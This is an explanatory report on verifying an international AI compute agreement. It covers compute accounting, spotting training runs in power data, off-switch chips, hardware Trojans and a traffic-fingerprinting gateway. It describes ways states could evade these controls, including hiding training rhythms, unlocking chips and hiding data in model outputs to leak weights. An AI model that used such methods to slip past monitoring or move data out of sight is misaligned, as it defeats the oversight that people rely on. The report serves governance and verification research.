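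### Compute accounting, with an example

Re-execution can confirm the declared jobs, but it cannot reveal a job that State A left out. Compute accounting looks for the missing job by comparing the declared work with physical measurements:

1. State A declares its jobs and the number of operations in each.
2. The verifier re-executes a random sample to check that the jobs are genuine and the counts are right.
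3. For each job, the verifier divides the number of operations by the chips' peak speed and by their likely utilisation. The result is the number of chip-hours the job should have taken.
4. Electricity meters on the servers show how many chip-hours the cluster was active.
5. The verifier subtracts the expected hours from the measured hours and investigates if the difference is larger than measurement error could explain.

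For example, State A's cluster of 20,000 H100s has 43.2 million chip-hours available over 90 days. Each chip can perform about 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. State A declares a training job of 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, for which the verifier expects a utilisation of 40%, give or take two percentage points. State A also declares 5.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for answering customers, at an expected utilisation of 10%, give or take one percentage point. The meters show 42 million active chip-hours, give or take 1%.

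| Million chip-hours | If the declared jobs ran efficiently | Best estimate | If they ran inefficiently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 23.8 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| Answering customers | 13.6 | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| Total explained | 37.4 | 40.0 | 43.0 |
| Measured activity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| Unexplained | 5.0 | 2.0 | None |

An honest state with slightly inefficient software and a cheating state with 5 million chip-hours to hide could make the same declaration. Those hours would keep about 2,300 chips busy for the full 90 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about 72% of the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

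The verifier could close this gap by always assuming efficient software, but an honest State A that matched the best estimate would then have to explain 4.6 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving honest states technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. Otherwise, the verifier has to tolerate the gap. At a larger data centre, such as one the size of Colossus 2, the same percentage error would leave room to hide more than 120,000 H100-equivalents.

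The error margins in the example are fairly generous to the verifier. Baker and colleagues report utilisation from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Meta also found that its training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because of the temperature.

State A might also exaggerate how much computing a declared job needed, for example by counting work it never did. Re-execution therefore has to check the number of operations as well as the answer. Baker and colleagues consider the exaggeration especially difficult to detect when it comes from unnecessary steps in the code.

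A verifier could instead estimate the number of operations directly from the energy the chips used. However, a chip's efficiency depends on its temperature, its clock speed and the type of calculation. During training, chips also often repeat calculations because that is quicker than retrieving stored results, so they perform more operations than the model strictly needs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives only an upper limit on the hidden computing that a given power record allows. It leaves open how tightly such measurements can constrain an operator who is trying to evade them.

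### Looking for the rhythm of training

Power readings can also reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. In most large training runs, the chips finish each step together before starting the next, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests an algorithm that follows this rhythm even when its pace drifts. In simulated data-centre power, the algorithm detected at least 96% of training runs at sites that claimed only to be answering customers, with a 1% false-alarm rate. That was within four percentage points of the theoretical maximum, but the simulated operator did not try to disguise the training. The method needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

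Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways of hiding the training, and only one worked. At its strongest, this method hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the algorithm still caught at least 87% of these runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. With one such test a day, an honest site would set off about one false alarm every three years.

In small-scale training, evasion also required 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. If State A had to hide its training this way, the 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the example would produce a model only as good as 2.0 to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would without evasion. A cheap meter can therefore make a secret run less useful even when it does not detect the run.

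The result applies best to a site that declares no training. State A's cluster has declared a training run, so the verifier would expect a training rhythm and would have to find a second one mixed in with it. The results come from simulated data centres, and a state laboratory could also look for a method beyond the eight tested.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the electrical current of a single NVIDIA H200 while training ran hidden inside declared customer work. In a real data centre, the verifier would have to install a sensor for every chip or separate thousands of such signals from one another and from the current drawn by the cooling equipment.

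### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The three human layers rely on a violation involving many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project could use fewer, but it would also need officials to authorise it, technicians to run the cluster and specialists to defeat the monitoring equipment.

A state can intimidate its employees and watch their communications, so an anonymous telephone line would offer them little protection. Baker and colleagues propose that the treaty require all relevant staff to visit an office that the verifier controls. All visits would last the same length of time, so the state could not tell who had said something important. At the office, employees could read the parts of State A's declaration that concern their own work and say whether they were true. An employee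 who knew nothing about a plan to cheat might still notice that a project had used only half the chips declared for it.

Rewards could encourage people to report cheating. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that their information leads to, and it awarded them about $600 million in 2023. Someone who reports a state might also need asylum, probably along with their family.

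State A's best defence is to keep the group small. Suppose fear reduces each participant's chance of reporting the plot to 0.2% a year, a tenth of the figure used earlier for a company. Over three years, the chance of at least one report would still be 83.5% for a plot of 300 people, but only 16.5% for a plot of 30. Baker and colleagues expect AI to help the state keep the group small by taking over some of the engineers' work, although people would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

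Interviews can reveal cheating even when the interviewees don't intend to. Inspectors could ask several employees separately about the same job and compare their answers. The questions would have to stay within an agreed scope to protect legitimate secrets, but State A could then prepare its staff for them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but recommend against developing them because governments could abuse them.

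Intelligence services can operate without State A's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than its own inspectors. But a government may refuse to reveal its sources, and other treaty members may not believe an accusation they cannot check. Intelligence may therefore be most useful for helping inspectors decide where to look.

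The human and technical layers also support each other, because each device that State A has to deceive requires more specialists, all of them potential sources. Offensive hardware security is a small field. One academic estimated that the United States had 100 to 200 researchers, including graduate students, and another put Europe's total at 200 or more. A verifier could give many of them a confidential way to report being approached by a government, but it would not reach specialists whom a state had trained in secret.

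### What has been built and tested?

Baker and colleagues think all six layers could eventually provide meaningful evidence, but they expect that states could get around the technical ones until researchers solve many problems. The mechanisms are at very different stages of development.

| Mechanism | Built or tested | Still a design or an open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Commercial products, which researchers have defeated several times | Complete workload records, and chips that resist an owner with a laboratory |
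| Network taps | Related network equipment | Suitable taps between AI chips, and a way to prove from traffic that no other job ran |
| FlexHEG | A prototype that measures power, and enclosures for small cryptographic processors | A full guarantee processor with an interlock, and an enclosure for AI chips |
| Re-execution | Experiments on training records, and software for sampled checks | Reliable detection of false records, and a cluster that two rival states both trust |
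| Compute accounting | Measurements on a single chip, and simulations of whole sites | Known error margins at a real site whose owner is trying to cheat |
| Human sources | Long use in financial regulation, arms control and espionage | A reporting programme for AI staff under a hostile government |

A verifier that had to start now would depend mainly on human sources, supported by seals, cameras and power meters. These could make a large secret run at a known site risky for State A, especially if the run needed hundreds of people. They would offer much less assurance against a few dozen trusted people using a small share of a very large cluster.

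## Which mechanisms hold against an owner who breaks the rules openly?

State A could also stop hiding, announce that it is leaving the treaty, send the inspectors home and use all its chips on the forbidden model. Seals and power meters could then prove only what State A has already admitted. That proof would restrain State A only if it still feared the response, such as an end to chip sales, which it presumably considered before leaving. Someone holding stolen chips in a country that ignores the theft has even less to fear from another report.

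Against an owner who breaks the rules openly, a mechanism has to stop the chips from working or at least delay their use. A delay gives other states time to respond, for example by resuming their own AI development.

Denial works only on chips that carry the mechanism. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a state willing to break the rules openly would also be willing to move its work to ordinary chips. Enforcement in a few selected data centres therefore adds little to verification. If nearly all AI chips carried the mechanism, a state with its own chip factories could still start making unrestricted ones, but building up a stock would take time, during which other states could react.

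### Chips that disable themselves

A tamper-responsive enclosure can protect a model from a thief just by erasing the chip's secret keys when someone opens it. But an owner who wants the computing power could still use the chip without those keys, so the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes three ways to permanently disable a chip. Capacitors could release a surge that burns out critical circuits, and manufacturers could add them without redesigning the main chip. One-time switches spread throughout the chip would be more thorough, but designers would have to include them from the start. A reactive material that destroys the chip with heat is a more experimental option. A less destructive alternative is to erase a key that the chip needs to unlock its firmware. However, if one employee of the manufacturer leaked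 an unlocked copy of the firmware, that copy might work on every chip.

The sensors need power even when the chip is in a shipping crate. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests a battery, and the chip would also disable itself if the battery failed. An honest owner who left chips in storage for too long could therefore lose the use of them.

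False triggers are much more expensive than false alarms. At the earlier rate of one per chip every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 10,000 a year, worth $300 million at $30,000 each. At one per chip every 1,000 years, it would lose 100 a year, or 0.1%, a modest addition to the about 0.45% of chips that operators in the study mentioned earlier already replaced each year. Nobody has shown that an enclosure for AI chips could achieve a false-trigger rate that low.

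Maintenance is harder too, because opening the enclosure to replace a faulty part would set off the response. A small enclosure around each chip would limit the loss, but it has to let heat out and data cables in. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies these as the main obstacles to enclosing AI chips. Petrie and colleagues calculate that an H100 cooled through two centimetres of copper would run 42 °C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. A large enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design, but one false trigger could destroy dozens of chips, and an attacker who got through would gain access to all of them.

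Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would typically accept an extra cost of 1–2%, rising to 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. Self-disabling chips also create a new risk, because a rival state could trigger the safety mechanism to destroy a country's computing power. Petrie and colleagues therefore require that nobody be able to trigger it maliciously on many chips at once.

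### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

An enclosure is a single barrier, and a state could probably get through the best ones available today. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the protection throughout the chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control something the chip needs, such as part of its addition circuitry or a junction that routes data. Each block would check its own signed licence and stop the function it controls when the licence expired.

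The blocks turn the chip off by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to an offline chip in an unknown location. Each block meters its own licence, and its allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The block stores only the public key, so an attacker who examined the chip would find no secret they could use to forge licences.

Petrie argues that the blocks would take up very little of the chip. Checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the remaining circuitry is small, so Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. This calculation assumes that the blocks' share of the chip's area equals their share of its transistors.

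The paper uses two different numbers of blocks. The area estimate uses 10,000, but the calculation of how many licences the system would issue uses 1,000. The paper also gives a figure of about 10 kilobytes for the data the blocks would send out when they request licences. At 16 bytes per request, that roughly fits 1,000 blocks, while 10,000 would send 160 kilobytes. Even 10 kilobytes could worry the owner of a data centre that is kept offline to protect its secrets.

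Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for an adequately protected block. Smart cards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to withstand attackers who measure or disturb them, and that circuitry takes space and power. Ansari thinks even well-resourced non-state groups could use equipment that anyone can buy to attack small blocks that lack this circuitry. The blocks would also be exposed across the chip's surface, with no enclosure.

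The design could still work if each block needed ten times as many transistors. At that size, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of an H100, but 1,000 would take up only 0.5%. A flaw shared by all the blocks would be more serious, because a method that defeated one might defeat them all. Petrie therefore suggests putting several types of block on each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none. Petrie also proposes adding a conventional enclosure, which would address part of Ansari's concern.

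The benefit of having many blocks depends on how many an attacker has to defeat. Petrie says in one place that the attacker must defeat every block and in another that the attacker must defeat a majority. Suppose an attacker succeeds against each block 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of defeating all 10,000 blocks is about 0.005%, but defeating a majority is almost certain. The design is therefore much stronger if a few undefeated blocks can spoil the chip's results than if the owner can work around them.

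As with stolen chips, the length of the licence matters. If State A left the treaty just after renewing 30-day licences for 100,000 H100s, it could still perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 40% utilisation, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. One-day licences would cut that to about a third of the threshold.

Petrie names the off-switch's primary adversary as a well-funded non-state group, such as a secret project with $1 billion, that wants to unlock chips in large numbers. Petrie treats a state that attacks its chips openly, as State A would, only as the "ambitious" case. Ansari rates off-switches as needing research and development, and manufacturers could include them only in new chips.

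### Could a state unlock 100,000 chips?

Ansari doubts that an overt state could alter thousands of chips one by one, but Petrie and Aarne do not rule it out. The answer depends on how long each chip takes and how often the attempt succeeds. Suppose State A has 100,000 restricted chips, and a technician needs ten hours to unlock one. The job takes a million hours, or 500 worker-years at 2,000 hours a year, so 1,000 technicians would finish in half a year. If each chip tied up a set of equipment for all ten hours and the equipment ran day and night, State A would need about 230 sets to finish in that time. A state that no longer has to hide could plausibly assemble that many technicians and that much equipment.

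The table varies the time per chip and the success rate. It assumes that a failed attempt ruins the chip.

| Hours per chip | Time for 1,000 technicians to attempt all 100,000 | Working chips after six months at 90% success | At 50% success | At 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 weeks | 90,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 6 months | 90,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 5 years | 9,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
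| 1,000 | 50 years | 900 | 500 | 100 |

Ansari's judgement looks wrong for an overt state at ten hours per chip and right at 1,000. No published measurement shows which figure is closer for an enclosure or an embedded off-switch on an AI chip.

Labour costs would not stop State A in the ten-hour case. At $100 an hour, the work would cost $1,000 per chip, compared with the chip's price of $30,000. The work would have to take 300 hours to cost as much as the chip. Failed attempts could cost far more than labour. At a 10% success rate, State A would ruin nine chips, worth $270,000, for each one it unlocked. It might still accept that loss if nobody would sell it more chips.

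An embedded off-switch is meant to make tampering both slower and more likely to fail. If defeating each of 10,000 blocks took a minute, one chip would take 167 hours and the whole fleet more than eight years. If a machine could defeat a block in a second, the fleet would take about seven weeks. Petrie places the most important security circuits right beside circuits the chip needs to work, so that trying to alter the security circuits may damage the chip.

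State A may not need all 100,000 chips. At 100 hours per chip and a 90% success rate, it could unlock 9,000 in six months. Those 9,000 could reach the AI Act's threshold in about a month, but they would be little use for a model that needed 100 times as much computing. A verifier therefore has to decide how much computing power it needs to deny before it can judge whether an attack "scales".

State A could bypass the licensing on all its chips, without attacking them one by one, if it found a logical flaw they share or stole the key that signs the licences. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. Someone could also disable the chips permanently by destroying every copy of the keys, so the key holders would need backups in several places.

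### Cutting the power

Inspectors can also stop a chip by turning off its electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten examine an arrangement in which states gather all their AI chips in monitored facilities, where the operator can cut the power from a single point. They consider a complete shutdown reliable even if every other check has failed. Four of the eight treaty proposals they compare include some form of kill-switch, but only one requires states to gather their chips in monitored facilities.

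That proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on physical control because the technical mechanisms are not ready. Until they are, according to the proposal, states would have to accept continuous on-site monitoring or keep the chips switched off. Reliable hardware mechanisms could later replace much of the on-site monitoring. The draft lets states keep making and using chips for permitted purposes, although it mentions destroying existing chips as an alternative.

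A power switch works after a breach only if someone other than the violator controls the site. If State A's own staff operate the switch, they will leave the power on. If foreign inspectors operate it on State A's territory, they can turn the chips off, but State A's police can remove the inspectors and turn the power back on. The shutdown might then last hours or days. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident in a shutdown, but they assess only its technical feasibility, not whether inspectors could keep control of the building.

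A lasting shutdown would require guards whom State A could not easily overpower, or a site in a country that would not hand the chips over. State A would have to agree to either arrangement in advance and trust foreigners with its chips and the secrets on them. If the chips were abroad, the host country might also cut the power for its own reasons.

If the chips had embedded off-switches, inspectors could lock them by controlling the site just long enough to cut the main power supply and the backups. Each security block resets to zero when the chip is switched on, so one interruption would wipe out whatever remained of a 30-day licence. State A would then have the building and the chips, but it would have to unlock the chips before using them.

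None of this helps with stolen chips, which are no longer in a monitored facility. Gathering chips together does make theft harder, because a missing chip is easier to notice and a thief has to get past the guards.

### Who may switch off another country's chips?

A state that buys chips with a remote off-switch gives whoever issues the licences power over its economy and perhaps its armed forces. Ansari's objection to foreign control is stronger because a few chip-producing countries, led by the United States, would hold most of that power. The comparison with nuclear inspections does not resolve this objection, because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities with the consent of the states that own them and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

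One reply is that several governments could share the authority. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. The chip would then stop only if all of them refused, so the United States could not disable another country's chips on its own.

This protects buyers well, but it fails if the violator, State A, is also an issuer, because it could license its own chips. Requiring more signatures would stop State A from doing this alone, but it would also let fewer states block a licence by refusing to sign. The table shows the trade-off for five issuing states, including State A.

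| Signatures needed for a licence | Refusals needed to stop a chip | What State A could do after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 5 | License its own chips |
| Any 2 | 4 | Keep its chips running with one ally |
| Any 3 | 3 | Keep its chips running with two allies |
| All 5 | 1 | Stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign |

Major states may not accept a three-signature requirement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that they will demand a veto over changes to the rules on their chips, because a group of rivals could otherwise write rules that harmed them. They would probably want a veto over licences too. The states most able to break a treaty openly are therefore the ones most likely to negotiate a way around the off-switch. Smuggled chips are an easier case, because the smuggler has no vote and the issuing states may all agree to refuse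 a licence.

Designers could also limit what the issuers can do. Petrie and colleagues propose that a chip could always return to a permanent set of basic rules, such as a maximum cluster size, regardless of what later updates required. Small users could then keep working during a dispute between governments. If the governments could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the existing ones, so one state could not shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature.

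Ansari notes that nobody has designed shared authorisation in detail. A related proposal would have several governments approve each large training run. Its open questions include who chooses the signatories, how they manage the keys and what happens when one does not respond. The last question is especially difficult for an off-switch, because a failed connection could stop a country's data centres if silence counts as refusal, and a violator gains by blocking messages if it counts as consent.

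An off-switch could even make a treaty less stable. If the treaty relied on verification alone and one state left, the others could immediately resume their own work. If every chip had built-in restrictions, a state could spend years secretly learning to remove them before it left. The other states would still have restricted chips and would need time to catch up. For this reason, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a treaty based on verification likely to be more stable, provided that it reduces the risks that led states to sign.

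The exception would be a violation too quick for the other states to respond in time. If State A could gain a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe within hours of leaving, the other states would need chips that stopped without waiting for a decision. The paper, written in April 2025, describes this scenario as not particularly plausible at the time.

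## What if the chip maker or the verifier cannot be trusted?

The ratings so far assume that the verification equipment works as intended and that its owner is the attacker. But a factory in State B might have made the processor that certifies State A's work, or a company in State A might have designed the enclosure around it. The device could withstand any attack by its owner and still contain a weakness that its maker planted in every unit. Inspectors might miss the weakness, because the reference device they use for comparison would have it too.

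State A also has reason to distrust the verifier, State B. The equipment handles State A's models, training data and code, so State B might use it to steal them. State B might also sabotage State A's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a bloc making its rival's licensing processors could hide a flaw in them and later use it to restrict the rival's chips. A mechanism therefore needs separate ratings against the owner, the suppliers and the verifier.

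### Who could plant a weakness?

Most companies that design chips pay another company to manufacture them, so several parties handle the design files. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that one person with access to those files could alter the finished chips without help from anyone else at the factory. Such an alteration is called a hardware Trojan. No software update can remove it, and it may keep working for the life of the chip.

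HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, reports that nobody has conclusively documented a hardware Trojan in practice, although subtle alterations are feasible. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because a successful Trojan would stay hidden.

Designers could also plant weaknesses. *International Security Applications* mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The manufacturer is in a particularly strong position. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) notes that attestation in trusted execution environments is rooted in the company that made the chip. A government that could compel that company might obtain valid signatures for false reports, and the verifier could not easily tell.

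### Can rivals build a device that both trust?

The rivals could design and manufacture the device together. *International Security Applications* suggests starting from open-source security projects such as OpenTitan, whose designs anyone can examine, or designing a new device from scratch. Each side would have to justify every design choice, making a deliberate weakness harder to disguise. Joint design should work better for software and processor logic than for enclosures, because designers can prove some properties of logic mathematically but have no comparable method for physical defences.

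Both sides would then have to check that the factory followed the design. Under the proposal, representatives of each bloc would watch production, and a party other than the manufacturer would test every processor. Testing sites and customers would receive processors at random, so that nobody could steer an altered batch to a particular site or customer. Inspectors would also test about one finished device in 1,000 much more thoroughly and examine some of those under a microscope.

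If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If inspectors examined only a tenth of the sampled devices under a microscope, their chance of examining an altered one would fall to 9.5%. A thief who wants one model may need only one altered device, which would have a 0.1% chance of being sampled.

An altered chip may look normal even under a microscope. Dorschel and colleagues studied published electron-microscope images of four chips, each made with a different process. In all four, some standard components with different functions looked the same or almost the same. They used these lookalikes to design a backdoor that the same kind of inspection would miss in an open-source processor. Lookalikes were most common in the finest of the four manufacturing processes, and leading AI chips are made with much finer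 processes.

Designers can defend against this attack by identifying the lookalike components in advance and avoiding them, with little effect on the chip's area or speed. A small guarantee processor could also use an older manufacturing process, which has fewer lookalikes. However, the study assumes that the attacker can only swap standard components. A factory that was dishonest throughout could do much more. More sensitive imaging might reveal some of those further alterations, but imaging a whole chip this way would be expensive.

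*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available countermeasures and finds none sufficient by itself. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips and neutral organisations carrying out the checks. Cankaya is more pessimistic and advises researchers to stop prioritising general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

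Joint development would also take time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one to three years to add a secure processor and enclosure to existing hardware. New chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time to replace most of the old ones.

### Two processors from two suppliers

Rival blocs that cannot agree on one processor could use a device that contains two. In a design from *International Security Applications*, each bloc makes one processor to a shared specification, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Both processors would have to produce the same false certificate, so a weakness that one bloc planted in its own processor would be useless unless the other bloc's processor also failed. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs would not collude.

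State A controls the processor it made, so it only needs to find an accidental flaw in State B's. Against State A, the pair is therefore no stronger than State B's processor alone. A flaw in the shared specification could affect both processors.

The rule that outputs must match also makes sabotage possible. If State B could make its processor give a wrong answer on command, it could lock State A's chips. The designers would have to decide how the device recovers from a mismatch, and if recovery is too easy, State A could use it to get around the check.

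The system also needs a component to compare the two outputs and an enclosure to protect it. *International Security Applications* accepts that both sides would need to trust this enclosure and suggests placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to make them hard to open. Exchanging the processors in the same way would be dangerous, because the maker might use them to restrict its rival's chips.

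### A system without mutually trusted chips

The scheme in Cankaya's 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, does not need a processor that both sides trust. Each side relies only on processors it trusts and checks what the other side's devices send out. The few parts that both must trust contain no digital logic, so inspectors can examine them. One example is an optical splitter, a piece of fused glass fibre that sends the same light down two paths.

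The paper is a draft that invites experts to find its faults, and nobody has built the whole system. It would work in four stages:

1. **Capture.** Network taps record the data entering and leaving State A's servers. The taps run no software, which leaves little for a hacker to attack.
2. **Commitment.** The taps send State B only cryptographic commitments, the short digital fingerprints described at the beginning. A splitter gives State A a copy of this signal. State A recalculates the fingerprints from its own records to make sure that the taps sent nothing else. It keeps the full records and a list of the jobs they belong to.
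3. **Challenge.** Days or months later, State B picks fingerprints at random. State A has to supply the matching records.
4. **Evaluation.** The records enter an isolated environment inside State A's own data centre. It contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by State A, one by State B and one by a third party. All three receive the same records, rerun the work and check whether it followed the rules. A result leaves only if they agree, and normally it says little more than which records passed.

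If a record is missing or altered, State A has failed the challenge. If the rerun gives a different answer, State A may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the two states have to investigate. If the three clusters disagree, no result leaves, and the states also have to investigate.

Rerunning large models requires fast AI chips, which State B may not trust. Cankaya proposes pairing each fast chip with a small, simple processor that State B does trust. The small processor gives the fast chip the inputs but not the answer State A claims it obtained, so a compromised chip cannot simply return the expected answer.

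State B's devices could also hide stolen information in the timing or strength of a light signal. To prevent this, State A converts each outgoing signal to electricity and sends it again as a new light signal, at times State A chooses. State B's device receives a copy of the new signal and can check that State A did not change the message.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated environment. State A could use one to show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. These proofs are still slow to generate. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, a single chip took about 13 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

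### What still has to be trusted

Without mutually trusted chips, much of the security depends on the building. The continuous monitoring that Cankaya assumes has to cover who enters, which devices they touch, the cables to the taps and the outside of the site. If State A could run one unmonitored cable to its servers, the taps would miss everything that passed through it. Sensors also have to detect radio and sound signals that could carry data out without a cable.

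Inspectors would check the splitters, one-way links and enclosures at random. Cankaya wants these parts to be easy to replace, so that either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

Each state also has to trust its own processors. Cankaya treats a processor as untrustworthy unless the side relying on it made it at home, so this is difficult for a country without a chip industry. Cankaya suggests building some devices from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. The factory cannot know in advance which circuit it would need to sabotage. But *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?* (Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn, 2025) describes how hard it is for users to verify that FPGAs contain no Trojans, so FPGAs reduce the problem without removing it.

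| Approach | What both sides still have to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design and manufacture | The finished processor and its enclosure | Nobody can prove that a complex chip contains no planted weakness |
| Processors from two suppliers | The comparison mechanism and its enclosure | Either supplier might be able to lock the device |
| Cankaya's system | Guarding, cabling and simple optical parts | Hidden connections, and many parts that nobody has tested together |

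The two hardware approaches could also enforce rules, for example by withholding a licence. Cankaya's system only supplies evidence, so it is less useful against an owner who breaks the rules openly, but it gives a malicious verifier no built-in way to disable chips.

### Fingerprinting a whole cluster's traffic

The capture stage has the most detailed design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya and four colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026, with a further version in June) describes a gateway that fingerprints a cluster's traffic and removes hidden signals from it.

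The threat model treats both states as attackers. State A tries to get the results of an undeclared job out of the cluster, and State B tries to extract State A's secrets through the gateway. The gateway is meant to make the undeclared job pointless by trapping its results inside the cluster, though it does not prevent the job from running.

The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips of the H100's generation would send out at most 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second. This assumes that each chip produces 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second and that the system wraps each token in about 200 bytes of data, a deliberately wasteful amount.

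State A would need to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. State B would store up to 200 petabytes of fingerprints. According to the paper, a demonstration device should cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and the parts should cost much less.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* simulates the gateway in Python instead of building it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the estimated traffic. The paper relies on earlier work to argue that hardware could be fast enough.

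| Part of the gateway | Evidence cited |
|---|---|
| Copying signals with optical splitters | Established commercial equipment |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | A network switch that handled 100 gigabits a second, but assumed a single trusted operator |
| Calculating fingerprints | An FPGA design rated at 34 gigabits a second per unit, so twelve units would handle about 410 |
| The complete data path in hardware | None |

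This supports the claim that the individual parts are feasible but does not show that they work together. A full test would have to send realistic traffic through every part at full speed while specialists tried to defeat the gateway. The paper says that the design needs to be validated empirically and attacked by outside experts.

Its main results are calculations of how much information could still escape. The largest leak is through the AI models' answers. Because these can vary slightly when the verifier reruns the work, a dishonest operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token without being noticed. A cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Leaks through faked hardware failures would be far smaller, at about 1,000 bits a day.

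The proposed remedy is to make the answers exactly repeatable, so that any hidden information would show up as a difference. According to the paper, the developer DeepSeek has released software that does this for a leading model. Until operators adopt such software, the gateway can slow the theft of a finished model but cannot reliably prevent it.

The paper also calculates how much State B could learn from the fingerprints. With one specialised chip and a month, State B could recover a meaningful passage by guessing if the fingerprint covered fewer than about seven tokens. The paper therefore recommends that each fingerprint cover at least ten.

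The gateway is not meant to detect undeclared clusters, physically guard the site, or check whether a declared job was allowed. It does not limit hidden messages coming into the cluster or monitor the much faster links between the chips. It also cannot stop a job whose useful result is very short. A single sentence of advice contains a few hundred bits, which could escape in a day even through the smallest leak the paper calculates.

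### Would it work in a large data centre?

Cankaya wants a system that takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Those targets may be hard to meet because exact reruns depend on every part of the software behaving consistently. Changing one program may slightly change the results, and large operators change their software often.

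Cankaya replies that the operator needs to record only a few facts, such as the type of chip, the software versions and how the chips divided the work. Only one of these, the number of requests the chips process together, changes while a model answers customers. Cankaya has used this information to simulate the original chips in software and reproduce exactly the answers of a model with 4 billion parameters. This is good evidence that exact reruns are possible, but Cankaya did not write the simulator for speed, and a data centre would have to check far larger models.

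Training is harder to monitor than answering customers. A few hundred chips can answer customers by themselves, so taps around them capture the relevant traffic. A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so the monitored perimeter would have to surround the whole cluster, or the taps would have to handle the fast internal links. Cankaya suggests tapping a random selection of those links, but engineers are still studying whether that is feasible at full speed.

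Some of the simpler parts do not exist yet either. Cankaya says the system could in principle use off-the-shelf components, but that nobody has built an FPGA version of the device that removes hidden signals. It is also an open question how to install the taps securely and power them. A deployment time of weeks is therefore plausible only after engineers have finished and tested the designs.

### Can random checks find subtle misuse?

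Random sampling is good at finding false records. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day, and the operator uses 100 of the chips to produce about 11,000 zero-knowledge proofs. If every proof succeeds, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, but that could still be almost 5 million requests a day.

Using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as planning a cyberattack, is harder to detect. The record is genuine and the rerun matches, so the verifier has to judge what the text means. Cankaya proposes "inspector agents", AI models that read the sampled records and report a verdict.

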